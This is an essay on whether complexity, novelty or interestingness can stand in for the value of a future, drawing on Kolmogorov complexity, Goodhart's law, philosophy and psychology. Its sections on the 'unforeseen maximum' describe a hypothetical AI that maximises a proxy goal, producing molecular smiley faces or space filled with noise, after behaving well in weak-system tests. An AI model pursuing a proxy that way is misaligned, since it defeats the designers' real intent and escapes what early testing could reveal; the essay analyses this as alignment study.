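# Complexity and interestingness as proxies for the value of a future

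## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Complexity and interestingness are among the criteria people have proposed for judging how good a possible future would be. Some proposals measure the length of a thing's description, others the work it takes to produce the thing or the amount an observer could learn from it. They share the idea that a future rich in variety and structure is better than a dull one, so measuring that richness might be a way to estimate how good the future is. A few authors go further and propose such a measure as the goal of a powerful AI.

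A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about, such as exam marks for learning. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. Most current machine-learning systems have a utility function or something equivalent, such as a reward function or a loss function, as Eckersley notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. A quantity can work well as a proxy but badly as a utility function, and most of the trouble with complexity comes from taking it as a proxy and then using it as a utility function.

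Two pairs of futures show the difficulty. In the first pair, one future holds a civilisation spread over many star systems, with its own sciences, languages, friendships, quarrels and new kinds of music. In the other, a machine has turned all the matter within reach into identical paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI. Nearly everyone prefers the civilisation, which is also far more complex, so complexity and value agree in this pair. A full description of the paperclips would fit on a page, since it need only give the shape of one, their spacing and their number, but no library could hold a full description of the civilisation.

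A universe of random noise, in which every particle is placed by chance, would take even longer to describe fully than that civilisation, because no part of the noise helps to predict any other part. Yet nobody lives there and nothing happens that anyone could care about, so its complexity doesn't make it valuable. *Measuring Complexity* (Szabo 1994) makes the same point with smaller objects, noting that a hot gas takes a large number of bits to describe, just as the DNA of a California condor does.

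### Kolmogorov complexity

An object is "longer to describe" if it has a higher Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is defined as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object. Changing the programming language shifts K(x) by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object, because you can write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of the program. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) gives this argument and the standard definition.

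Take three strings, each a million bits long.

The first consists of zeros. A program that loops a million times and prints a zero each time will produce it. Writing one million in binary takes 20 bits, and the loop adds a small fixed number of bits, so K is tiny.

The second comes from a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits, and the best way to output a typical random string is to store it whole and print it.

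The third string is a short novel. At eight bits a character, a million bits hold 125,000 characters, a little less than *Alice in Wonderland*. Bellard reports in *ts_zip* that the ordinary compression program xz reduces a file of that book from 152,089 bytes, or about 1.2 million bits, to 48,492 bytes. His own program, which uses a language model to predict each next piece of text, reduces it to 21,713 bytes. At those rates, a novel of exactly a million bits would shrink to roughly 320,000 bits with xz and 143,000 with the language model. The smaller figure understates the novel's complexity, though, because nobody can unpack the file without the model, which has 169 million parameters. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* adds the size of the decompressing program to the size of the compressed file, which is closer to Kolmogorov's definition.

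In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that each character gives a reader who already knows English about one bit of new information. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a similar estimate from a language model. At that rate, our novel would contain about 125,000 bits for such a reader. The true figure may be lower. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that on web text the number of bits needed per character keeps falling as the model is given more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

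All these numbers are upper limits, because no general procedure can compute K and a better compressor might always turn up. In practice, as Aaronson and colleagues say, the size of a compressed file is often a reasonable estimate. There is little doubt about the order of the three strings anyway. A novel compresses a great deal because its words repeat and its sentences follow grammatical rules. But it also contains many facts that do not follow from one another, so a few lines of code could never produce it. Its K is therefore well above that of the zeros and well below that of the coin tosses.

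That order is the problem with the second pair of futures. Kolmogorov complexity ranks the coin tosses highest, but Aaronson and colleagues point out that a measure of interestingness should be low for both simple and random objects. Other definitions of complexity try to fix this. The reasoning in the rest of this section applies to them too, because it concerns what happens when any proxy is optimized.

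### Three different claims

People who praise complexity may have any of three things in mind.

- **Identity:** complexity is what value consists in. A complex future has intrinsic value, value for its own sake, because of its complexity and nothing else.
- **Correlation:** in the cases we know, more complex things tend to be more valuable.
- **Maximisation:** an agent that made complexity as high as it could would bring about a valuable future.

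If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, anyone who holds the identity claim must prefer the noise to the civilisation. Hardly anyone accepts this, and the usual response is to look for a better measure. The example doesn't refute the correlation claim, since a tendency can have exceptions, and that claim is quite likely true. The maximisation claim is the one that matters to somebody choosing a goal for an AI. It would follow from the identity claim, but it does not follow from the correlation claim, which is the one most of the evidence supports.

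The gap between complexity and value is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, the mildest of which is measurement error. If complexity equalled value plus random noise, the most complex future would be a little less valuable than its complexity suggested, but it would still be the best bet. A defender of maximisation needs the gap to be of this harmless kind.

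It isn't, and the random universe is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart: worlds where the proxy is extreme may be very unlike the ordinary worlds where people observed the relation. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), illustrates this with height and basketball. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

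The same post contains a small mathematical model. Each possible outcome is a point, with its proxy score U on one axis and its true value V on the other. U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, but only points within a certain circle are physically possible. A search draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points finds a higher U and, because of the correlation, usually a higher V too. With enough draws, the search reaches the edge of the circle. The highest possible U is where the circle crosses the U axis, and V there is zero, no better than the average outcome.

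Suppose, for example, that the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 10, measured in standard deviations of each variable. An outcome with U = 5 has an expected V of about 4. Above about U = 7.8, the largest V the circle permits, √(100 − U²), is lower than the 0.8 × U expected from the correlation. At U = 9.9, no outcome has a V above about 1.4. The correlation is accurate for most outcomes, but hard optimisation selects outcomes far from the majority.

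The proxy also has a causal problem, because much of the complexity we admire in a rainforest or a city comes from living things and from people pursuing what they want, and so does much of the value. Somebody who raises complexity in another way has no reason to expect value to increase too. Garrabrant compares such a person to one who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

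### The unforeseen maximum

A designer can fall into this trap even if every comparison he makes is correct. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-authors explain how in *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what is good). Below, U is the proxy, V is the designer's own standard of goodness, and E denotes an expected value.

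1. The designer thinks of some set of policies, Π_N. Of these, policy π₁ has the highest expected U.
2. He checks π₁ against V and finds it good. He concludes that an AI that maximises U will do π₁, or something like it, and that this would be splendid.
3. The AI searches a larger set, Π_M. It contains π₁, but it also contains a policy π₀ that never occurred to him, with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].
4. Under V, π₀ is far worse than π₁, perhaps a catastrophe.

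The entry's simplest example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. The designer pictures happy people, but the AI finds that it can get many more smiles by turning matter into tiny molecular smiley faces. The entry also applies the schema to a real proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's goal of ever-better compression of sensory data. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample to it based on encryption. For Kolmogorov complexity, U is the length of the shortest description of the future, π₁ is to nurture a varied civilisation, and π₀ is to fill all available space with noise.

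Arbital's entry suggests that an intelligent designer could overlook π₀ because people searching for ways to score well on U look, without noticing, for ways that are also normal and attractive. Someone asked how to make the universe more complex thinks of art and ecosystems but not of static, because nobody would want static. If that is right, a long list of pleasing examples is weak support for a proposed goal, since the search that produced the list also left out the counterexamples.

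Experiments with a weak system may not help either. An early AI with complexity as its goal might have only a few options, such as writing a stranger story, adding a species to a simulated ecosystem, or varying a melody. These options form a set Π_L, which lies inside Π_M and leaves out π₀. The highest-scoring option in Π_L may well be good, in which case the system behaves well in every test and its makers gain confidence. When the system becomes more capable, π₀ becomes available, and noise now scores higher than stories even though the utility function hasn't changed. The early stage corresponds to the range below U = 7.8 in the circle model, where more search reliably increases value.

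Penalising a bad option once somebody has spotted it is the natural fix, but according to the entry, the next-highest option is often similar and has the same fault. If we ban pure noise, for example, noise with a little pattern in it may take its place. Searching less hard gives some protection, though a policy that is good enough by U can still be poor by V.

The schema does not prove that every proxy has a disastrous maximum. For each measure, someone has to produce a π₀ and show that it would score higher, so the proposals need to be examined one by one. The schema is also a much weaker objection to someone who uses complexity only to compare a few ordinary options, with no strong optimiser at work.

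### Complex values and complex outcomes

Writing on AI also uses the word "complexity" in "complexity of value", the thesis that no short specification captures what humans value. The thesis is about the Kolmogorov complexity of the standard used to judge a world, and a world that meets the standard may have any level of complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, and "adventure and novelty". Few of these seem to reduce to the others, and hardly any has a simple definition that would separate its valuable forms from its worthless ones.

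Novelty is on the list, so it has some weight under the thesis. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* uses it to show how much could be lost if a single value were missing. A future with all our values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience for ever. This is a reason to give an agent novelty as one of its values, but not as its only value, because it would then lack all the others.

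The thesis that our values are complex counts against complexity as a goal, though it can easily be misread as praise of complex futures. "Make the universe as complex as possible" is a very short instruction, so if the thesis is correct, that instruction is almost certainly wrong. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry could imagine only people with "some sort of extropian complexity-maximizing view" being ready to commit irrevocably to a concrete goal in the near future (extropians were a group of technological optimists). The thesis rules out only short goals that name the desired result directly. It allows short indirect instructions, such as one to find out what people want and act on it.

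Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and decision theory, used an imagined alien to show that complex values can lead to a simple universe. The alien has every value that a typical human has, plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. His values are therefore at least as complex as ours, and while he can't fulfill that wish, he lives much as we do. But if he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, it will make the universe simple and uniform.

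Wei Dai thought that something similar might be true of humans. Many of our desires would be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, since a person can use only so much food or have so many friends. A few desires may have no such limit, and those would then shape most of what gets built. He did not claim to know which desires these are, or that the result would be simple. His argument also assumes that each value contributes separately to the total. If satisfying an unlimited desire is worth little unless a limited one is also satisfied, the goal has to include both. Even a simple goal can lead to an intricate world, so we can't infer how complex the world will be from how complex the goal is.

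The thesis itself is open to doubt. In the discussion under *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, one participant maintains that we have no argument showing that our "actual values", rather than just our present opinions about them, are complex. Another replies that a safe AI would probably still need a complex utility function, since most simple ones lead to futures we would not want. Maximizing complexity could be an exception among simple goals, but anyone who thinks so still has to show that the future with the highest complexity score is worth having.

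## Why complexity, variety and interest seem to track value

People who expect a very complex future to be worth having can give several reasons. Rich worlds look better than monotonous ones, easy pleasures look shallow, a copy seems to add less than an original, and almost nobody wants to be bored for ever. These are separate arguments, and they differ in how much they prove. Some would show, if they worked, that complexity is the only thing that has value, some show that variety is one good among others, and some show only that complexity usually accompanies good things.

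### Unity in variety

The oldest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he held that God chose the most perfect of all possible worlds, the one with the simplest laws and the richest phenomena. He gave the example of ink dots scattered at random on a sheet of paper. A geometer can always find a curve that runs through all the dots, so even they follow a rule, but we call them irregular if the rule is very intricate. Since every world follows some rule, an orderly world must follow a short one.

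This is surprisingly close to Kolmogorov complexity, and it points the opposite way from a goal of making K as high as possible. Suppose a world starts in state s₀ and follows deterministic laws L. A program can output its state at time t by running the laws from the beginning for t steps, so

K(sₜ) ≤ K(L) + K(s₀) + K(t) + c,

where c is a small constant. K(t) is tiny, because writing the age of our universe in seconds takes only 59 bits. If the laws and the starting state are simple, the world keeps a short description however much happens in it. Leibniz's best world would therefore score near the bottom on Kolmogorov complexity. The universe of random noise would fail his test, because no law much shorter than the noise itself produces it. What he admired was a large return of phenomena from a small stock of laws, and a measure of that has to count something other than length of description.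 Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye have built an ethics on one candidate, logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it.

Even so, simple laws and rich phenomena don't guarantee anything good. A one-line formula generates the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification. A universe containing nothing but pictures of it would satisfy both halves of the criterion. Later in the *Discourse*, Leibniz himself says that the happiness of minds is God's principal aim, so in his system variety under simple laws is a mark of the best world but not all that makes it best.

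Robert Nozick came much closer to the identity claim in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its degree of organic unity, which rises with the diversity of its material and with how tightly that material is unified. He took the idea from aesthetics, where critics have long praised works that unify varied material. A living animal has a lot of both diversity and unity, whereas a scrapyard has little unity and a salt crystal has little diversity. Organic unity also fits the common ranking of people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. It also handles the two extremes that trouble Kolmogorov complexity, since noise has no unity and a field of paperclips has no diversity.

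But parts can be unified for any purpose. A secret police force that coordinates thousands of informers, card files, safe houses and prisons has more organic unity than a muddled force of the same size, and it is worse. A defender of Nozick can reply that the force lowers the total by breaking up other unities, such as families, friendships and its victims' plans. That may be right, but the verdict then depends on whether the victims lose more structure than the police gain, and it would be odd to have to find that out before condemning the police. Pain raises the same problem. A toothache is bad because of how it feels, and somebody who learned that toothaches have an elegant internal organisation would still want theirs treated. Organic unity is plausibly part of what makes a symphony, a theory or a life good, but it doesn't seem to be the whole of value.

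The physicist Freeman Dyson made a different kind of claim in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). His principle of maximum diversity holds that the laws of nature and the initial conditions make the universe as interesting as possible. This is a conjecture about what the universe is like, and it implies nothing about what anyone should aim for unless we also assume that whatever the universe tends to produce is good. Dyson acknowledged that, on his principle, life is possible but not too easy, and that maximum diversity often brings maximum stress, so that we survive by a narrow margin. A spectator might welcome such a history for its drama, but the people living through its plagues would have less reason to. If the principle is true, interest accompanies disaster as well as life and mind, so it tracks value only loosely at best.

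### The pleasure wire

Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly. Many people who think pleasure is good still find the prospect repellent. In the LessWrong post *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry suggests that its simplicity repels us. Happiness seems worth pursuing when it comes from complex stimuli processed by complex circuits in the head, but bad when it comes from a wire, a resistor and a battery. He adds that he objects less to hallucinogens than to drugs that merely induce pleasure. He offers this as a rough idea about how people judge, and says it would be no objection that an AI couldn't use it.

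But the wire differs from ordinary happiness in much more than complexity. A person on the wire learns nothing, finishes nothing and keeps no one company. To see how much the simplicity matters, we should hold everything else fixed. If a computer set the timing of each pulse by an enormously elaborate calculation and the pleasure stayed the same, the cause of the happiness would be extremely complex, but the life would be no more attractive. Few people are repelled by the pleasure of warm sun on the face, even though it is simple.

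One commenter under the post similarly objected that people want you to be happy for specific reasons, which just happen not to be simple. We are glad if a friend enjoys a painting, he wrote, but we would be less glad if her joy came from counting the red and black cars on the way to work and finding that the greatest common divisor of the two numbers was prime. Dmytry replied that this is a bad example, because checking a divisor is far simpler than recognising an image. He thought we would object much less if somebody found happiness in an arbitrary but really complex pursuit.

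The commenters then offered Dmytry a hypothetical pill that would make his happiness depend on a hash function, a rule that scrambles its input into an output with no visible pattern. The function would be far more complex than whatever triggers his happiness now, and unrelated to it. Dmytry answered that hash functions are easy to compute and only hard to reverse, and that a person who delights in breaking codes leads a respectable life. But the codebreaker is solving problems and using a skill, so her case reintroduces the other differences. Someone on the pill would simply feel happy whenever the function gave the right output. The commenters also pointed out that hash functions don't have to be simple, since one could pick a function of any complexity at random.

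Dmytry agreed that we don't regard something entirely random as complex. His opponent suspected that he was counting only the information he found interesting, and that suspicion looks right. This seriously weakens the argument, because if "complex" means "full of the kind of information we care about", then it's nearly true by definition that we care about complex things.

Another commenter compared complexity in morality with consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with one another, but if you aim for consistency, you may change a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, people value many particular things, so a life that contains them is complex, and the complexity is a result of the valuing rather than its cause. Dmytry answered that consistent systems, such as mathematics, are useful. But mathematics establishes what follows from given assumptions, not which assumptions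 are true. The comparison does suggest a modest use for complexity as a check. Just as inconsistent beliefs must include a false one, a very simple picture of the ideal life has probably left something out.

When pressed, Dmytry moved from the complexity of things to the size of our mental picture of them. He noted that we represent strangers more abstractly than friends and care about them less. We may have evolved to use the size of the mental picture as a quick sign of who belongs to the tribe. This is an interesting psychological hypothesis, but the better it explains our feelings, the less it justifies them, because a stranger's broken leg hurts him just as much however abstractly we picture him. Dmytry also accepted that anyone who pursued complexity at face value would be pursuing entropy, and remarked that one could maximise it by heating a person to the highest attainable temperature.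 The wireheading argument shows that complexity usually accompanies the things we want happiness to come from, but it gives no reason to think that complexity is even one component of value.

### Copies and near-copies

Complexity does better with repetition. Imagine that a computer runs a human mind through a whole life and then runs the same program again, with exactly the same experiences. Many people feel that the second run adds less than a different person's life would. Simple addition of happiness can't explain that feeling, since it counts the second run in full. Dmytry pointed out that measures of complexity behave more like the intuition. For two descriptions a and b,

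K(a, b) ≈ K(a) + K(b | a),

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs b when it already has a. If the two lives have nothing in common, the complexities add up like ordinary numbers. If the lives are identical, the second term almost vanishes.

The term is small but not zero for near-copies. An 80-year life lasts about 42 million minutes. If two lives differ only in their last five minutes, and every minute takes about equally long to describe, the second life adds roughly 1/8,400,000 as much as the first.

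Dmytry thought this helped with a well-known puzzle, which asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an astronomical number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Many people choose to prevent the torture however large the number grows. A measure of complexity can give the same answer, because the specks are so alike that each further one adds almost nothing. But the same reasoning applies to agony. If two copies of a person go through an identical year of torture, the pair is scarcely more complex than one copy, so by this measure sparing one of them would achieve almost nothing. That is much harder to accept than the same conclusion about dust specks or repeated pleasures.

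The two reactions are consistent if a life has value in more than one way. A life matters to whoever lives it, and a copy matters in this way as much as the original. A life may also add to the variety of the world. Complexity can measure only this second kind of value, and a copy adds very little of it.

In his 2009 post *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity*, Wei Dai asks how much you would pay to see a typical film once or 100 times, and how much you would pay to save one stranger's life or 100 strangers' lives. Few people would pay 100 times as much in either case. We call this boredom with films and scope insensitivity with lives, meaning that concern fails to grow with the number of people affected. Yudkowsky had treated boredom as something valuable to protect and scope insensitivity as a mistake to correct, and Wei Dai wanted to know what justified the difference. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*,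 he recalls that many of his early posts pointed out places where Yudkowsky had not been careful enough, and gives this post as one of two examples.

He separated feelings from decisions. Saving two people doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, but someone can still decide to count each life equally. Nobody urges us to count each showing of a film equally, because the film is worth nothing to us apart from our enjoyment of it. So anyone who counts each life equally needs a reason that doesn't apply just as well to films. The good feeling of saving a stranger isn't such a reason, because watching a well-made film also feels good.

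One reader replied that the two cases aren't parallel, because the 100 showings are all of one film while the 100 strangers are different people. They said a fair comparison would involve saving 100 copies of one stranger. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how to value copies. Another reader observed that we can't learn from ordinary rescues whether value grows in proportion to numbers. Suppose the value of a population is the square root of its size. With eight billion people alive, saving 100 of them is still worth 100 times as much as saving one, to within a few parts in a billion. The two ways of counting give noticeably different answers only when the numbers become enormous.

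A toy model shows what happens then. Assume there are D kinds of life different enough to count as different, that N lives are drawn from these kinds at random, and that value is the number of kinds that somebody lives. The expected value is

D × (1 − e^(−N/D)).

Let D, the number of possible kinds of life, be 10²⁰, a figure chosen only for the example. With ten billion people, the expected number of repeats is about a half, so counting kinds and counting people give almost the same answer. With 10²² people, nearly every kind of life occurs, but on average only one life in 100 adds a new kind. At that point, someone who counts only variety sees no value in making more people, however happy they would be. Someone who counts only happy lives, one by one, has the opposite problem, because their best plan may be to find the happiest life that a given amount of matter can support and fill the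 galaxies with copies of it.

The model also depends heavily on D. If every difference counts, lives that take only 1,000 bits to describe come in about 10³⁰¹ kinds, more than any physically possible population could use up. If only important differences count, D might be small enough to matter. Which differences are important depends on our values, and we can't determine that by measuring complexity.

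Wei Dai's bet was that after long reflection people would lose some of their boredoms but not all, and would care more about strangers without ever valuing lives in full proportion to their number. If he's right, variety is one component of value, alongside what each life is worth to the person who lives it.

### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky writes in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that losing any one of three human qualities (boredom, sympathy and consciousness) would mean losing most of the expected value of the future. He doesn't object to all repetition. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with the laws of physics staying the same from day to day, and we shouldn't want to get bored with thinking or with changing our beliefs when the evidence changes.

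Yudkowsky proposes that we look for novelty at the middle level, between the small operations that keep us going and the large commitments that make us who we are. Playing one level of a video game forever ought to be boring, even if the shade of the pixels changed each time. As a first approximation, something is novel if a person can still gain a new insight from it. By that standard, a screen of static is not novel, even though every frame is different, because it contains nothing to learn.

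To show why the level at which a mind judges novelty matters, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games because each one is different. Then it sees its own code and finds the same subroutines sorting and scoring moves in every game. If boredom extended to a mind's own way of thinking, every possible activity would become dull at once. Yudkowsky thinks a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its most general methods of thought from boredom, just as we don't get bored of breathing.

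He calls this steady supply of novelty a terminal value, something people want for its own sake. In his account, we evolved boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty whether or not it leads to anything. He doesn't expect every intelligent agent to share the trait, since an agent can explore efficiently without getting bored.

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He noted that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. He added that when they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it. Yudkowsky answered that such lives look the same only from a distance, and asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film each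 time they go to the cinema.

His answer shows that people avoid exact repetition, which is a much weaker claim than the one he set out to defend. A person can vary his dinners for 50 years without gaining an insight from any of them. Another commenter noted that some players want each new instalment of an elaborate game series, while others play the same racing game thousands of times, or go bowling, and enjoy it every time. If a future AI gave everyone ever more complex fun, it would waste resources on the bowlers. The commenter suggested that it might be fairer to divide the resources equally, so that one group could use its half for complexity and the other could make its half last longer.

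Some replies defended Yudkowsky by finding novelty in the racing game, in its fine details or in the company of friends. There is some truth in this, but if playing the same game for the thousandth time counts as novel, then almost everything does, and the claim that we need novelty loses most of its content.

*Against Against Boredom* argues that something would still be wrong with a repetitive future if people could switch off their boredom, because doing so would serve their feelings and not their well-being. It also says that nobody would need to remove boredom in a world with enough interesting things in it. Wei Dai had also noticed a practical danger. A music lover might reasonably wish that his favourite piece still moved him as it did the first time. But someone who edits away a few boredoms and leaves the others may end up endlessly repeating the one thing that no longer bores him.

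Many people value novelty for its own sake, though they want different amounts of it, and some may want very little. That makes it a component of value, at least for them. On Yudkowsky's view it is no more than a component, because boredom, which leads people to seek novelty, is only one of the three things he lists. Without the other two, sympathy and consciousness, he thinks most of the value would be lost however much novelty remained.

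### Interest as part of a good life

A long enough future might run out of interesting things. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that superintelligent AI arrives safely, that people govern it well, and that it leaves them rich and unemployed. Nobody's effort is then needed for anything, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Technology that can alter the brain could remove the feeling of boredom, but whether life would still be interesting in some more objective sense is a harder question. *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of the book under the same title on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Bostrom spends many pages on this question, asking whether very long lives and astronomical populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer came away convinced that he was confused.

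Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the development of machine superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade if the change is fast, and then fall far below even the dullest periods of human history. He suggests that by then people or machines may already have made the most important discoveries. Another reader of the book dismissed the forecast as patently false, and it does depend on ranking discoveries by importance and assuming that the important ones run out. But if the forecast is right and interest is the only thing of value, a happy civilisation that lasted a billion years would have its most valuable years in the first decade or so, and its citizens would be wrong to think that their later centuries were going well.

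Bostrom's own discussion suggests otherwise. *Book Review*, the Astral Codex Ten post on the book, quotes a passage in which he grants that a few decades of study might permanently exhaust a person's interest in Shakespeare. He contrasts this with the pleasure of a cup of tea, which may never have the intense value of discovering a deep truth about human nature, but which renews itself. The 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had long before. Anyone who agrees about the tea accepts a source of value that doesn't depend on novelty. Interest is still one component of value, but quite possibly one that declines over time.

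Psychologists have tried to measure how much people want an interesting life. Oishi and Westgate (2021), in *A psychologically rich life*, argue that their field has recognised only the happy life and the meaningful life as good, and has neglected a third kind. A psychologically rich life is full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Young (2021), in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"*, describes how the pair tried to show that it is distinct from the other two. They had 500 students rate how well words such as "enjoyable", "fulfilling", "dramatic" and "monotonous" described their lives, and the ratings fell into three groups that matched the three kinds of life. The adjectives in a few hundred obituaries from the United States and Singapore grouped in the same way. Berkessel, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Lives well lived*, have since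 set out to replicate the three groups with 333 newspaper obituaries and another 1,200, although Oishi is also on that team.

None of this shows that people regard a rich life as good, so the researchers asked them. Participants in nine countries described their ideal lives and then had to choose just one of the three kinds:

| Kind of life | Share choosing it, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
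| Happy | 49.7% to 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% to 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | about 7% (Singapore) to 17% (Germany) |

The first two rows come from Scientific American and the last from Young. When people didn't have to choose, their ideal lives contained elements of happiness, meaning and psychological richness. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, an article on psychologically rich entertainment, reports a similar pattern in how they rated their actual lives. Average richness was above the midpoint of the scale everywhere except Japan and Singapore, but happiness and meaning scored higher.

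Oishi's team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. These shares are much larger than those in the forced choice, perhaps because people who put happiness first can still regret a dull decision. The team had not preregistered either survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

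The forced choice is evidence against interest being the whole of a good life, since at least four in five people in every country put something else first. But it is fairly good evidence that interest is one component, because some people would give up happiness and meaning for it. Oishi claims only that a rich life is another form of good life, alongside happy and meaningful ones, and that some people prefer it.

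Richness also differs from happiness in his data. Students who studied abroad came back with higher richness scores than students who stayed on campus, while their happiness and meaning scores didn't change. The two groups had started with similar scores, but the travellers had chosen to go, so the trip may not explain all of the difference. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) asked 158 students and then 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. In both groups, grief was among the emotions associated with a psychologically rich life, along with delight for the students and thrill for the adults. The link with grief was consistent but weak. Among the students, it appeared in about nine out of ten repeated analyses, but grief's weight was about an eighth of passion's in one of the two main statistical models and zero in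 the other.

If grief can make a life richer, then a life may become richer without becoming better. Oishi and Westgate see this as an advantage, because someone who values a change of perspective may find something worthwhile in a hard life that is neither happy nor meaningful. The psychologist Todd Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, thinks his field embraced the idea too quickly. He asks readers to say quickly which of two people's lives went better, and says that anyone who hesitates has found the theory's weak point.

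## Information content, structure and logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity would rank random static above a civilisation, so people who think complex futures are good need a better measure. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several, mostly for purposes unrelated to ethics. Each corrects a fault in a simpler measure, and for each we can ask what a future would have to contain to score highest.

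### Entropy

Entropy is the usual measure of disorder in physics. Ludwig Boltzmann's version groups together all the exact arrangements of particles that look the same to us. The entropy of an arrangement is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements in its group and k is a constant. Shannon's version measures how many bits it takes, on average, to record which of several possible messages arrived.

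We can model a cup of coffee and cream as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, half of them holding cream. Only one arrangement has all the cream in the top half, and the logarithm of one is zero, so it takes zero bits to say which arrangement we have. If the cream can be anywhere, there are about 2^9,993 arrangements, and it takes about 9,993 bits. Nearly all of these arrangements also have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 9,993 bits. As Aaronson and colleagues note, random objects score highest on all three measures.

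The measures can still disagree when a simple rule produces disorder. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) gives the example of a chaotic but deterministic process, whose output can have high Shannon entropy even though a short program generates it.

If we rank futures by physical entropy, heat death ranks highest, because energy has then spread out so evenly that nothing more can happen. The physicist Carroll estimates that this is about 10^100 years away. He also points out that the Earth emits roughly 20 infrared photons for every photon of visible light it receives from the Sun, which multiplies the entropy by about 20. A bare rock in the same orbit would do much the same, so life hardly affects the total. Someone who wanted to maximize entropy would try to bring about heat death sooner. If we rank futures by Kolmogorov complexity instead, random static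 again ranks highest.

### Sophistication

According to Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Kolmogorov remarked in the 1970s that a random string, despite its high complexity, is one of the least interesting strings imaginable. Once we know that it's random, there is nothing else worth knowing about it. The remedy was to split the description of an object in two. One part states the object's regularities by describing a set S of similar objects. The other part picks the object x out of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits if the set has |S| members. Sophistication is the length of the part that states the regularities:

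soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) for which x is in S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then stops. The constant c allows the two parts together to be slightly longer than the shortest description of x.

For a million zeros, S can contain only that string, which a tiny program can list. For a million coin tosses, S can be the set of all million-bit strings, which a tiny program can also list. Both strings therefore have low sophistication. A novel should have higher sophistication, because its regularities include spelling, grammar and the facts of the story, and those take many bits to state.

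Anything a simple process produces has low sophistication. Suppose a short program uses coin tosses to generate x. Aaronson and colleagues take S to be the set of all outputs about as likely as x. The program and a few extra bits describe that set, and x is almost certainly a typical member of it. If our universe began simply and follows simple laws with some randomness, the argument applies to the state of the whole universe at every moment. A flourishing civilisation and heat death would have almost the same sophistication, so we couldn't use it to decide which to prefer.

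Some strings have very high sophistication, but nobody can name one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes this to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that limits what a formal system can prove about the complexity of particular strings. Sophistication never exceeds Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so a million-bit string with nearly the highest possible sophistication must have a Kolmogorov complexity close to a million bits. No compression program could shorten it noticeably, and it would look like static on a screen.

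Its score is also fragile. If c is slightly larger, the set of all million-bit strings becomes an acceptable S, and the sophistication drops to almost nothing. So although sophistication is meant to exclude noise, nobody could tell the string with the highest score from noise.

These results assume unlimited computing time, which no real observer has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that an encrypted message is effectively random to an observer with limited computing power. In 2011, Aaronson proposed a version of sophistication with a time limit while trying to answer Carroll's question of why physical systems seem to become more interesting and then less so, while their entropy only rises.

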